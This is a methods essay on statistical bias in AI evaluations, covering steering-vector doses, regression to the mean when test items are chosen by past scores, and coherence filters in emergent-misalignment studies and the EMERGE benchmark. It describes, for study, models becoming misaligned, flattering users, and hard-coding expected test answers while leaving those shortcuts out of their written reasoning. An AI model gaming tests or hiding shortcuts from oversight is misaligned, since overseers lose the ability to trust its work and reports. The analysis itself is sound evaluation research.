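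The rule sets the dose by limiting incoherence, not by maximizing misalignment. Defining the dose as the strongest one within that limit is legitimate, and it suits the question of what each feature can do before the text breaks down. Chance can still affect the result if the same prompts are used to set the dose and to measure misalignment. A dose with a true incoherence rate of 12% may show 9% by luck, and the reported misalignment then comes from a stronger dose than the rule allows. This error is probably small.

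The choice of features is the more serious problem, because it did depend on misalignment. The evaluation had only 44 prompts, so some of the best 40 of 1,000 features will have scored well by chance. Chance probably doesn't explain the results for the ten features the team finally studied, since steering against them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The experiment is good evidence that these directions can cause misalignment, but confirming the exact percentages and the ranking of the features would require new prompts, with the doses already fixed.

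Publishing the effect at every dose removes the need to pick one dose, but summarising the curve takes care. Tan and colleagues use the slope of a straight line through the effects at seven doses. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) objects to comparing two settings by the ratio of their slopes, because the ratio depends on the doses and becomes unreliable near a ceiling. Suppose a dose α has an effect of 100α/(1 + α) in chat, and a model acting as an agent needs twice the dose for the same effect. The agent shows 67% of the chat effect at a dose of 1 and 92% at a dose of 10, even though it needs twice the dose in both cases.

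### Prompts that move the wrong way

An average effect can hide prompts on which steering backfires. Tan and colleagues tested steering on 40 datasets with two models and calculated the slope separately for each prompt. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the prompts.

Part of the variation in Tan's datasets came from the answer letters. In some datasets the vector worked better when the wanted answer was A, and in others when it was B, even though the training pairs were balanced. The letter was therefore an effect modifier, meaning that it changed the size of the steering effect, and correcting for the model's baseline preference would not remove its influence. Models can also have an ordinary preference for one letter, such as Gemma's 93% bias towards option A in the test that Kelkar and colleagues used. A fixed preference adds the same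 amount to the log-odds with and without steering, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

Braun and colleagues tried to fix the problem by building vectors from seven kinds of training prompt, some with added instructions or worked examples. They tested the vectors on 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B. The average effect was positive for every kind of prompt, but 29% to 43% of the test samples, depending on the kind, moved in the opposite direction to the one intended. Across individual datasets, the share ranged from 3% to 50%.

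Braun's thesis extends these experiments with the same model and datasets, so it isn't an independent replication. Between 9.5% and 22.5% of samples moved the wrong way in the six most steerable datasets, and about half did in the six least steerable. The seven kinds of vector tended to succeed on the same datasets, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs. They agreed much less on individual samples, where some pairs were negatively correlated. Whether a behaviour can be steered therefore seems to be a fairly stable property of the dataset, while which prompts move the wrong way depends heavily on how the researcher built the vector.

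These shares count a tiny shift in the wrong direction the same as a large one, and many of the shifts may not have changed the model's answer. If shifts follow a normal distribution whose standard deviation is twice its average, 31% of them will be negative. But some shifts in the wrong direction are not trivial. In the test of the sycophancy vector by Luo and colleagues, at least seven of the 128 items moved the wrong way by 1.5 or more, although the average shift was +4.23.

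### When to split the results and when to average

Grouping results by answer letter or topic shows where the vector works, and it creates no bias because both are fixed before steering begins. To get a single overall figure, the researcher averages over the groups with weights that suit the claim. Suppose that steering raises the log-odds of the wanted answer by 3 when that answer is A and lowers them by 1 when it is B. The average is 1 if both letters are equally common and 2.2 if the wanted answer is A in 80% of the test. Equal weights make sense for letters because the letter itself doesn't matter. The easiest way to get them is to ask every question with its answer options in both orders, as Kelkar and colleagues did. Topics should instead be weighted by how often real users ask about them.

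The choice of training prompts for a steering vector is like the choice of a training seed. It can stay fixed when the claim is about one particular vector, but a claim about contrastive activation addition (CAA) in general should be based on results averaged over several reasonable ways of building the vector.

Researchers should not exclude prompts that moved the wrong way, because the direction of the shift is part of the outcome. Excluding them would give any vector a positive average effect, including a random one. The share of prompts that moved the wrong way is useful to report, but it is harder to measure when a judge scores written answers. Tan and Braun read the log-odds directly from the model, so their shifts contain no sampling noise. Suppose that in the 400-prompt experiment, steering lowers flattery by exactly 12 points on every prompt, and that the difference between one steered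 and one unsteered answer has a standard deviation of 20 points from sampling alone. About 27% of prompts would then appear to move the wrong way, although none does. With ten steered and ten unsteered answers per prompt, the figure would fall to about 3%.

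## Choosing test items by how the original model did on them

Researchers often choose prompts by how the original model scored on them. They look at problems the model used to fail to see whether training taught it anything new, and at problems it used to solve to see what training destroyed. But a score based on a limited number of answers is partly luck. A very low score usually reflects both a hard prompt and bad luck, so the model tends to score higher on that prompt the next time, even without any change to the model.

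Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Francis Galton first described it after finding that tall parents' children were, on average, shorter than their parents, and short parents' children were taller (*Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*). *Regression toward the mean*, an article on detecting it in medical data, gives the example of rehabilitation programmes, whose evaluators tend to credit the treatment with any recovery after it.

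### How selection creates an apparent effect

Suppose a prompt's first score is X = T + e, where T is the prompt's long-run average and e is luck. If both follow normal distributions and the average over all prompts is μ, then a prompt that first scored x has an expected second score of

μ + r(x − μ), where r = Var(T) / [Var(T) + Var(e)].

The number r is the reliability of the score. It is 1 if luck has no effect on the score and 0 if the score is entirely due to luck.

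In the invented steering experiment, the unsteered model averages 80 points for flattery on the 200 prompts about tastes. Suppose the researcher keeps the 50 prompts that scored highest in one run, with an average of 92, and that r is 0.5. If she ran the unsteered model on them again, they would average about 80 + 0.5 × 12 = 86. Steering lowers each score by 20 points, to an average of 66. If she compares 66 with the old 92, she will report an effect of −26 points, six of which are regression to the mean.

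The bias arises because she uses the same score twice, once to choose the 50 prompts and once as the original model's result. This selects on the outcome in one arm but not the other. Choosing prompts by a score from before the intervention would cause no bias if she then ran both arms again on those prompts.

Counts of "newly solved" problems are especially vulnerable to this selection effect, because the score on a problem with no successes can only stay the same or rise. Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems 1% of the time, and a researcher makes 128 attempts at each. About 28 of the problems would show no successes, since the chance of that is 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. If the researcher then made another 128 attempts at each with the same model, about 20 of those 28 (72%) would show at least one success and look newly solved. Requiring two successes instead of one would only partly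 fix this, since about 37% of the 28 would still pass.

### An audit with a frozen model

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in practice. They trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds, using 256 mathematics problems per round and filtering the solutions it trained on. STaR kept the model's own solutions that reached the known answer, while majority-vote self-training kept those that agreed with the model's most common answer. For comparison, the team also trained the model on correct solutions from a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, a form of distillation.

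They also ran a frozen-model control, in which they repeated the whole evaluation on the untrained model. If this model appears to start or stop solving a problem between runs, the change is a measurement artefact.

The simplest way to track individual problems is to generate one answer to each at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most likely token. On 200 problems from MATH-500, two such evaluations of the untrained model produced 9 apparent losses and 6 apparent gains. In a study without a control, it would look as if training had made the model lose more problems than it gained. One of the "lost" problems had a success rate of 89.8% at both evaluations when measured with 128 sampled answers.

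Even at temperature 0, a model can give different answers to the same prompt, because servers process requests in batches and the batching can change the output. When the team sent requests one at a time instead of 64 at once, the number of changed verdicts fell from 16 to 4 out of 200. When they judged each problem by 128 sampled answers and ignored small changes around a 50% success rate, they found one loss and no gains.

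### Why a stricter threshold was not enough

The team next looked at 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME competitions. The untrained model failed to solve 25 of them in its first 128 attempts at each, then "newly solved" 7 of the 25 in the next 128. It answered each of the seven correctly only once, so requiring at least two correct answers reduced the count to zero and seemed to fix the problem.

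That zero came from a single comparison. Every trained arm began with its own evaluation of the untrained model, so the team already had 11 of these evaluations, giving 110 ordered pairs to compare. The table shows the share of previously unsolved AIME problems that each model appeared to solve. The majority-vote model in this comparison had trained on the AIME questions themselves, without their answers.

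| Correct answers required (of 128) | Untrained, one comparison | Untrained, all 110 comparisons | Majority vote | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.0% | 17.6% | 14.3% | 54.5% |
| 2 | 0% | 5.8% | 4.8% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 0% | 2.3% | 0% | 45.5% |
| 5 | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 36.4% |

With two correct answers required, the untrained model still "solved" 5.8% of its unsolved problems on average, and 13.6% in the worst pair. The majority-vote model solved 4.8%, which is one problem out of 21. That would look like a small gain if we wrongly assumed the untrained model would score zero, but it is no better than the untrained model's average.

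A false-positive rate therefore needs an error margin. Xu and colleagues recalculated the 5.8% from every possible subset of their 11 evaluations. With four evaluations, about what a study with three trained arms and one control would have, the estimate ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%. Keeping it within two points of the final figure required nine evaluations. Calculating the rate from each problem's overall success rate, instead of measuring it, gave 4.4%, which is too low, partly because the calculation assigns zero probability of success to any problem with no recorded successes.

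### Testing each problem against a pooled baseline

Their repair has two parts. First, they pooled all 11 evaluations of the untrained model, which gave 1,408 attempts per problem and one baseline for every arm. Then they tested each problem separately with Fisher's exact test. Suppose the untrained model has no successes in 1,408 attempts and the trained model has two in 128. If training changed nothing, those two successes could have fallen anywhere among the 1,536 attempts, and the chance that both fell in the trained model's share is

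(128 / 1,536) × (127 / 1,535) ≈ 0.007.

The chance is 0.083 for a single success, so one lucky answer no longer counts as a discovery. The team also corrected for testing 60 problems at once. A problem needed two successes to pass against the pooled baseline, but would have needed seven if the baseline had been a single evaluation.

To check the method, they treated each evaluation of the untrained model in turn as if it came from a trained one. The test found no improvement on any problem in any of the 11 trials.

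The arms in the real comparison drew their training problems from the same source and kept similar numbers of solutions. The last column covers the 22 AIME problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts.

| Training method | Change in AIME accuracy, by seed (points) | Rarely solved problems improved, by seed |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 |
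| Majority vote | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 |
| STaR | +1.8 | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning on the majority vote | +1.6 | 1 |

Distillation improved 8 to 11 of the 22, and self-training improved 0 to 2. The reinforcement-learning model had begun to repeat itself endlessly by the end, so its count may be too low.

The pooled scores used to choose the 22 problems also serve as the baseline, so some regression to the mean must remain. It should be small with 1,408 attempts per problem, and the trials with untrained models showed no sign of it. It would also raise the counts for all the methods alike, since they share the same problems, so the gap between distillation and self-training is more trustworthy than either count alone.

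Distillation raised accuracy on the whole test much more than self-training did, and a method that helps everywhere will also help on hard problems. In a regression that controlled for each method's overall gain, distillation still showed an additional gain on rarely solved problems, 1.91 log-odds larger than STaR's.

The evidence is much weaker for the problems that the untrained model never solved, of which there were only ten. If a problem counts as improved when any training run improved it, distillation improved five and self-training improved two, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.35). The experiment also used only one model family, short training, and practice problems far easier than AIME. The results support the claim that this kind of self-training seldom helps with problems a model rarely solves, but they don't settle whether self-training can ever teach a model something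 entirely new.

The control also confirmed that some losses were real. On a separate set of 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, STaR lost 106 that the model had previously solved, and majority-vote training lost 88. A frozen model evaluated the same number of times typically lost 8. In each trained arm, the success rate on more than half of the lost problems fell by over 23.4 percentage points, the largest change on any problem across 20 frozen comparisons. Yet STaR's average accuracy rose by 5.6 points in the same run.

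### Token limits, seeds and small tests

The audit also found that cut-off answers can be mistaken for lost ability. Distillation lost 177 of the medium-difficulty problems, more than any other method. But the distilled model had picked up its teacher's long-winded style, and the share of answers cut off by the token limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3% after one round. Among the answers it finished, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.5%, while STaR's rose from 65.5% to 70.2%. Leaving out cut-off answers introduces its own bias, but the contrast is large enough to show that the 177 losses are weak evidence of lost ability, and the team excluded them.

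The ranking of the two self-training methods depended on the training seed. With the first seed, majority-vote training lost 0.55 problems for each one it gained and STaR lost 0.70, on a common set of 175 problems. With two more seeds, majority-vote training lost 1.53 and 1.33, while STaR lost 0.74 and 0.45. A study that used only the first seed could have recommended majority-vote training, even though it did worse than STaR with the other two.

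Two more failures came from tests that were too small. A pilot with 112 problems produced 24 gains and losses, but the team needed about 249 per arm to tell the methods apart. A safety test with ten harmful requests suggested that self-training had reduced refusals by 10 points. The team then ran a 50-request version three times on the same majority-vote models and found changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. Only the −11.5-point change was statistically significant, and someone who ran the test once and got that result could have published it as a safety finding.

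### Selecting on one set of answers and measuring on another

A simpler remedy for a study without 11 spare evaluations is to choose the items using one set of answers from the original model, then discard those answers and generate new ones for the baseline. The luck that got an item selected doesn't carry over to the new answers, so the comparison with the trained model is fair.

Xu and colleagues built their set of medium-difficulty problems this way, trying 10,999 problems eight times each and keeping 1,163 with success rates near 50%. The average success rate was 52.2% in the selection run and 55.2% in 128 fresh attempts. If they had reused the first figure as the baseline, every method's gain would have looked about three percentage points larger.

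Fresh answers can also test an existing claim. In the study of token limits, Yang examined 121 physics problems that reinforcement learning seemed to have made solvable. The trained model had solved each of them at least once, while the original had failed all eight attempts. Given 56 more attempts, the original solved 87 of them. Another 22 were no longer solved only by the trained model when Yang generated new answers, and in nine the difference was in the form of the answer, leaving three that only the trained model had solved.

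Yang also counted in the other direction, which requires no new answers from the models. Across 18 pairs of models, there were 128 cases where the trained model solved a problem that the original had got wrong eight times, and 153 cases of the reverse. The reverse count isn't a pure measure of chance, because training may have destroyed some abilities, but it shows that the 128 cases mean little when reported alone.

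Fresh answers help only if the researcher doesn't use them to select items again. If she generates a new baseline and then counts how many problems the trained model solves among those the original model never solved in that baseline, she repeats the original mistake. She should compare the models' average success rates over all the originally selected items, including those that no longer look hard.

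Sampling new answers from the same model also doesn't correct for chance effects of its training run. Suppose a developer builds a test from questions that one trained model reliably gets wrong. Another model trained by the same method with a different seed will probably do better on it, because some of the failures were peculiar to the first run. To compare training methods on such a test, the developer has to measure the baseline method's score on models from other training runs.

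The same approach works for choosing whole benchmarks. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) studied which questions get better or worse answers when a company moves from one GPT model to the next. They screened 11 benchmarks with 30 questions each, looking for ones where the models were neither always right nor always wrong. They then asked each model 900 questions, 50 times each. In each of the nine comparisons, between 12% and 24% of questions changed reliably, some for the better and some for the worse. The screening doesn't bias these figures through regression to the mean, because Xu and Wu left the screening answers out of the analysis, but the figures describe only benchmarks that passed the screen. Well-known tests such as MMLU-Pro failed because too few of their questions had mixed results, so a smaller share of their questions would probably change.

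### Starting from failures and unusual answers

Selection can also apply to single attempts. Developers of AI agents often collect failed runs, work out what went wrong and test a fix on those runs. *Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) studied a Qwen model playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of computer games whose rules the player has to discover. The researchers restored failed games and the model's conversation to a chosen point, then let the model continue ten times with a proposed fix and ten times without. At four such points, the model completed the level in 19 of 40 continuations without any fix. A developer who tested only the fixed version could have credited a useless change for success in nearly half of the continuations.

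A test of flattery can start from an answer that is unusual for the model. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked models many times whether the behaviour in short moral stories was wrong or acceptable. They then replayed conversations in which the model had given its less common verdict and the user disagreed. In nine of ten models, the user's fairly confident opinion raised the rate of switching by 33 to 77 percentage points compared with the same conversation without it.

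The models switched almost regardless of what the comment said, even though the switching looks like deference to the user. Huang and Zhang conclude that such tests mostly measure a return to the model's usual verdict. A control without the comment doesn't remove this effect, because models tend to keep an earlier answer until something prompts them to reconsider. A fairer test starts from each verdict as often as the model normally gives it, or reports results for the two starting verdicts separately.

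### Subsets by topic and subsets by result

Grouping questions by topic and grouping them by the original model's score can give very different results for the same change. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked Llama 3 and its successor Llama 3.1 the same 2,000 questions ten times each. Overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points. Among 454 questions on which the old version had scored 20% or less, 163 reliably improved and none got worse. Among 187 on which it had scored 80% or more, none improved and 105 got worse. Testing only the hard questions would therefore make the update look much better than it was, and testing only the easy ones would make it look much worse.

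Luck explains part of this pattern, and the limits of the scale explain another part. A question with a score of 10% can't fall by 17 points, the smallest change that Cacioli's method could detect. Cacioli also removed questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong. This took many unchanged questions out of these two groups and made change look more common.

Grouping the questions by subject gave a more useful result. Llama 3.1 improved in law, psychology and economics but got worse in physics, while an update to a Qwen model made it worse in law. A question's subject doesn't depend on how lucky the old model was, so choosing questions by subject can't cause regression to the mean. The same is true of a question's source, its date or a difficulty rating people gave it beforehand. Choosing by any of these changes which questions the result applies to, but it doesn't bias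 the comparison.

A subset of problems the model can't have memorised may still be too small to be informative. Half of the AIME problems in the audit by Xu and colleagues dated from 2026, after Qwen3-8B's training data ends, so the model can't have memorised them. Ten of these were rarely solved. Distillation improved six and self-training improved two. This is the same direction as the main result, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.17).

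Grouping test items by topic is harmless in itself, but reporting only a topic picked for its result is misleading. If an intervention has no effect and a researcher tests it separately on 20 independent topics, there is a 64% chance that at least one topic gives a p-value below 0.05.

The game experiment shows a milder version of the problem. Aioanei and colleagues noticed that the model overlooked a bar that briefly turned orange in one game, and they wrote a cue to point out such colours. At the point where they had noticed this, the cue raised the number of completed levels from 9 to 17 out of 20. At three points in other games, the model completed 14 of 30 levels both with and without the cue. Both arms used fresh continuations, so regression to the mean can't explain the first result, and the cue may well help in that game. But the first result alone would have greatly overstated how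 much the cue helps elsewhere.

A promising result on a subset of items is a reason to test again on new ones. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) describes such a test of a change to a model's internal activations. The researchers first fixed which part of the network to change and the rule for choosing the change, then tested it on 250 items they hadn't used before, without selecting any by whether the model failed on them. If no new items are available, a researcher can set aside half of the existing ones before looking at any results. If she has already looked, she can at least label the analysis as chosen after seeing the data, as Yang does for two adjustments.

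## Dropping incoherent, refused or cut-off answers

Discarding incoherent, refused or cut-off answers can bias a comparison, even if the researcher generated fresh answers from both arms. Steering or fine-tuning can change whether an answer is coherent, is a refusal or runs out of tokens, so all three are post-intervention variables. If she filters by any of them, each arm's own answers determine which of its prompts stay in, and the two arms can end up covering different prompts even though both began with the same list.

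In *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres use an imaginary civics course to explain the problem. The course is randomly assigned to students to raise voter turnout. Suppose it works by making many students more interested in politics, and an analyst compares only the students whose interest is low afterwards. In the treated group, these are the students whom the course failed to interest, and they come disproportionately from poorer families. The untreated students with low interest include some whom the course would have interested. The untreated students may therefore vote more, which would make the course appear to lower turnout.

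In a linear model, the filtered comparison gives

true effect + γ · [average u among treated cases kept − average u among untreated cases kept],

where u is anything else that influences the outcome, such as family income, and γ is the strength of that influence. Random assignment makes the bracket zero on average in the full sample, and filtering undoes this. The resulting bias can have any size and either sign, it doesn't shrink as data accumulate, and the analyst may never have measured u.

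The mistake is common even among professional experimenters. Montgomery and colleagues checked 75 experimental articles published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014. Of these, 35 conditioned on something the treatment could have changed, and nine showed that it had. These counts don't measure how many conclusions were wrong.

### A filter that doubles the misalignment rate

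In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher tests whether a steering vector makes a model misaligned. She asks the model 100 questions with and without the vector, and each arm gives the same answer every time.

| | Original model | Steered model |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 10 | 10 |
| Aligned answers | 90 | 40 |
| Incoherent answers | 0 | 50 |
| Misaligned, as a share of all answers | 10% | 10% |
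| Misaligned, as a share of coherent answers | 10% | 20% |

The same ten questions produce the misaligned answers in both arms. Steering only turned 50 of the 90 aligned answers into gibberish. Dropping the incoherent answers doubles the misalignment rate from 10% to 20%, even though no answer became misaligned.

In the formula, u is 1 for the ten questions that get misaligned answers and 0 for the rest, γ is 1, and the true effect is zero. The average u is 0.10 for the original model's answers and 0.20 for the steered answers that pass the filter, so the whole 10-point difference is bias.

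If a filter keeps a share k of an arm's answers, it can multiply the rate by at most 1/k, which is 2 in this case. It can also lower the rate. If steering had garbled the ten misaligned answers and 40 aligned ones, the filtered rate would have fallen to zero, and the vector would have appeared to eliminate misalignment.

### The always-coherent group

The filtered rates compare 100 questions in one arm with 50 in the other. A fair comparison needs the same questions in both arms, and the natural choice is the always-coherent group, the questions that get a coherent answer in both. A researcher who has stored both models' answers can list these questions, whereas nobody can list the equivalent patients in a clinical trial, because each patient experiences only one arm. Of the 50 questions in the group here, ten get misaligned answers without steering and ten with it, so steering has zero effect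 on the group's misalignment rate.

Readers of a published paper often have only the totals for each arm. They can still work out the steered model's rate in the always-coherent group, because every question was coherent without steering, so the group consists of the 50 that stayed coherent with it. That rate is 10/50, or 20%. The original model's rate in the group is unknown, since the totals don't show how many of its ten misaligned answers belong to those 50 questions. Two extreme cases fit the same totals:

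| Original answer → steered answer | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned → misaligned | 10 | 0 |
| Misaligned → incoherent | 0 | 10 |
| Aligned → misaligned | 0 | 10 |
| Aligned → aligned | 40 | 40 |
| Aligned → incoherent | 50 | 40 |
| Original rate in the always-coherent group | 20% | 0% |
| Effect on the always-coherent group | 0 points | 20 points |

The effect therefore lies between 0 and 20 points. Case A is true in this example, but nobody could tell that from the totals.

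More generally, let r₀ be the original model's misalignment rate among its coherent answers, and let k be the share of those answers whose questions stay coherent after the intervention. The original model's rate in the always-coherent group is then at least

max(0, (r₀ − (1 − k)) / k)

and at most

min(1, r₀ / k).

Subtracting each of these two limits from the steered model's filtered rate gives the bounds on the effect. The bounds are much tighter when the filter removes few answers. If steering had garbled only five of the aligned answers, the bounds would run from 0 to about 5 points.

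The calculation assumes that the intervention never makes an incoherent answer coherent. This must be true here because the original model gave no incoherent answers. If both arms produce some, the totals aren't enough to work out how many questions get coherent answers in both arms. For example, if half the answers in each arm are incoherent, there might be no such questions.

Random sampling adds a difficulty, because the same model may answer a question coherently once and incoherently the next time. Suppose each model's answer rates are the same on all 100 questions. The original model gives misaligned answers 10% of the time and aligned ones 90%. The steered model gives misaligned answers 10% of the time, aligned ones 40% and gibberish 50%. With ten answers per question, almost every question gets at least one coherent answer from each model. Restricting the comparison to questions with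 a coherent answer from both models therefore removes almost nothing, and the misalignment rates among coherent answers are still 10% and 20%.

Matching questions corrects for differences between questions, but not for which answers to the same question were dropped. To correct for that, the researcher would need to know what each randomly sampled answer would have been in the other arm. Using the same random draws in both arms is one way to define this, but the two texts soon diverge. The bounds are still valid, and are again 0 to 20 points.

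### The coherence filter in studies of emergent misalignment

Studies of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow harmful task misbehaves on unrelated subjects, usually filter answers by coherence. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and separately for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is at least 50.

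This rule defines which answers to count but not what to divide by. Dividing by all answers gives a joint rate, the share of answers that are both coherent and misaligned. Dividing by only the coherent answers gives the filtered rate from the example. The two rates change differently when a model starts to become incoherent, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* illustrates.

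That study ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on identical answers after two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The differences between the model's activations in the two cases gave a small set of directions, called the persona subspace. Adding these directions to the original model's activations produced joint misalignment rates of 0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4% as the dose rose. At least 98% of answers stayed coherent over this range, and a random vector of equal length produced no misalignment.

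One dose higher, the joint rate fell to 5.4%. Someone who saw only that curve might think that the model had recovered. In fact only 4.7% of its answers were still coherent, and 87.4% of those were misaligned. (The joint rate can't really exceed the coherent share, so the study probably averaged the two figures differently.)

The filtered rate of 87.4% also needs careful interpretation, because it is based on only about 33 of 700 answers. The unsteered model gave no misaligned answers, so filtering alone could not have produced the misalignment in those 33, which is a real effect of steering. It is less clear that the last increase in dose made the effect stronger. Nearly half the coherent answers were already misaligned one step earlier. If the higher dose garbled aligned answers more readily than misaligned ones, the filtered rate could have reached 87.4% without any new misaligned answers.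 The bounds on the effect of that last step run from about −13 to +87 points. The paper's conclusion that the effect "never reverses" is plausible, but these totals can't establish it.

The study's main statistic avoids the problem because it is the slope of the curve over the doses at which nearly all answers stay coherent, a range fixed before the run. When a filter keeps 98% of answers, it can raise a rate by a factor of at most 1.02. The filter also had no effect in the study's main fine-tuning experiment, where every answer passed it. The lowest coherence score among the 2,100 answers from the ordinary fine-tuned models was 70.

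The alignment cut-off caused more trouble than the coherence cut-off. The judge used only ten different alignment scores across those 2,100 answers, and more than four fifths of the answers scored either 20 or 30. Only scores below 30 count as misaligned, so the misalignment rate depended largely on how often the judge gave 20 instead of 30. The study therefore relied on average alignment scores for this experiment, and for most other experiments it relied on the probabilities the model assigned to fixed answers.

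A coarse judge may also have contributed to a result that reversed the original finding about insecure code. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while models trained on the same code with a stated teaching purpose did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. But each model gave only 400 answers to eight questions. Three of the questions never produced a misaligned answer from any model, and one question accounted for most of the misaligned answers in every arm. The test failed to reproduce the usual gap, but it provides only weak evidence that the teaching data did more harm.

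### The EMERGE benchmark

The EMERGE benchmark, by Domingues and colleagues, uses the filtered rate on a much larger scale. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 harmful datasets, with one training seed per combination, and tested them on 3,202 prompts covering eight behaviours, including deception, hallucination and dangerous advice. The models wrote ten answers to each prompt, and two judge models scored them. The misalignment rate for each behaviour covers only answers with a coherence score above 50. The benchmark then expresses each change as a share of the room left for the rate to rise:

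Δ = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

Whether EMERGE counts refusals depends on the behaviour. For dangerous content, abuse, hostility to humans and help with weapons of mass destruction, a refusal is the desired outcome, so EMERGE keeps it in the denominator as an aligned answer. For hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination, EMERGE drops refusals from the rates, because the judge compares each answer with a reference and a refusal contains nothing to compare.

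The second rule can hide a real change. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 factual questions and invents answers to 30 of the other 60. After fine-tuning, it answers all 100 and invents 50 of the answers. The hallucination rate among answered questions is 50% both times, but users now receive 50 false answers instead of 30. Refusal rates changed little in EMERGE, by between −6.3 and +3.8 percentage points on average for each model, so this rule probably had a modest effect on most of the averages.

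Coherence changed much more, with the share of coherent answers falling by 26.5 points for Qwen3-8B and 23.0 points for Ministral-3-14B, which had the largest overall shift towards misalignment. Domingues and colleagues warn that when coherence drops this far, the remaining answers may be a skewed subset.

If nearly all of Qwen3-8B's answers were coherent before training, then k was about 0.735 afterwards, and selection could multiply a rate by at most 1/k, or 1.36. Before training, the model hallucinated in 34.8% of its scored answers. In the worst case, where training made only truthful answers incoherent, the filter alone would raise this to 47.3%, a Δ of 0.19. The measured Δ was 0.32, so selection could account for more than half of it but not all. This estimate uses the model's average loss of coherence, which may differ from the loss on hallucination questions. For hostility to humans,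 the rate before training was 0.0% and the measured Δ was 0.235. Dropping answers can't produce that increase, because there were practically no hostile answers whose share could rise.

As a check, the team recalculated every shift using only items scored both before and after training. Across 752 combinations of model, dataset and behaviour, the new shifts correlated at 1.00 with the originals, and the ranking was unchanged. This is good evidence that differences between prompts don't drive the ranking. It is weaker evidence about the size of the shifts, because the correlation would still be 1.00 if filtering inflated them all by the same proportion. The check may also miss selection among the ten answers to one prompt, because a prompt can remain in both sets after the filter has removed most of its answers.

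Changing the thresholds had little effect either. The team tried three thresholds for coherence and five for misalignment. No combination did more than swap two neighbouring models in the ranking of eight, and the overall scores varied by only 3% to 12%, excluding one model whose score was almost zero.

The controls trained on harmless answers help rule out other explanations. For deception, the average Δ was 0.429 after harmful training and −0.114 after harmless training. But a control accounts for the selection caused by dropping incoherent answers only if harmless training produces about as many of them as harmful training does. Researchers should therefore compare coherence after harmful and harmless training, as well as between the fine-tuned and original models.

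### Dropping code, familiar topics and failed runs

Some studies filter by what an answer contains. When Dubiński and colleagues tested models trained on insecure code for teaching, they used separate judges for alignment, coherence and the presence of code. For questions worded like requests for class materials, they dropped answers that were incoherent or contained code. For questions placed in a coding template, they dropped only incoherent answers.

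Setting code aside is sensible because these models had trained on insecure code, so writing more of it would not show that their misbehaviour had spread to other subjects. But the training and the wording of the question can both affect how often a model answers in code, so the presence of code is a post-intervention variable. The resulting misalignment rates are also hard to compare, because the two filters exclude different kinds of answer. GPT-4o's rate, for example, was 0.3% with the class wording and 0.4% with the coding template.

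The filter is unlikely to explain the team's main result, a misalignment rate of 7.1% for GPT-4.1 with the class wording, compared with almost zero for the standard questions. If the standard rate was 0.5%, the filter would have had to remove at least 93% of the answers to raise it to 7.1%, even if it kept every misaligned one. Readers could make this check exactly if the team published how many answers each filter removed.

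The persona study excluded answers on the same topic as the training data, again to separate a narrow habit from a broad one. In one experiment, it compared ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning that could not change certain directions in the weights. The misalignment rates were 33.7% and 33.3% before the exclusion and 22.6% and 20.9% after, so the gap grew from 0.4 to 1.7 points. With about 700 answers per arm, both gaps are within the noise, but the exclusion clearly matters when effects are small.

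EMERGE handles the same problem more safely by classifying the prompts instead of the answers. For example, it leaves out coding questions for a model trained on insecure code, regardless of how the model would have replied. The intervention can't change a prompt's subject, so this exclusion doesn't bias the comparison, although the results then apply only to the remaining subjects.

Researchers can also drop whole training runs. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models on data that can teach a model to take on Hitler's persona, adding an instruction meant to stop the persona from appearing in ordinary use. The instruction worked in nine runs, and they left the tenth out of the later analysis. That choice suits their question of whether models that look safe still misbehave when a prompt resembles the training instruction. An estimate of how well the method works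 on average must include all ten runs.

### Shortcuts that the model does not mention

The way a researcher detects an outcome can also act as a filter. Suppose a developer trains a model with a penalty for taking shortcuts, such as hard-coding the answers that a test expects, and counts shortcuts by reading the model's written reasoning. Over 100 tasks, the model takes 40 shortcuts both before and after training, but 30 of them appear in its reasoning before and only 10 after, so the developer's count falls by two thirds.

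The model has to take a shortcut and then write about it for the shortcut to count as openly discussed. The penalty could reduce the count by changing either behavior, and you can't tell from the count alone which one changed.

In the persona study, misaligned answers seemed to disappear from the joint rate at the highest dose because few answers were coherent enough to count. Similarly, shortcuts seem to disappear from the count here because the model mentions fewer of them. Dividing by all tasks doesn't solve this, because the unmentioned shortcuts are missing from the numerator. The researcher needs to check both arms for shortcuts with a method that doesn't depend on disclosure, such as inspecting the submitted work or running hidden tests on it.

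### Alternatives to filtering, and when to keep a filter

The table applies each method to the example with 100 questions.

| Method | Result | What it measures | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate among coherent answers | +10 points | How often a coherent answer is misaligned | The arms cover different questions |
| Joint rate over all answers | 0 points | Total effect on coherent, misaligned answers | A broken model looks safe |
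| Same questions in both arms | 0 points | Effect on the always-coherent group | Ignores other questions, and can fail when coherence varies between answers to one question |
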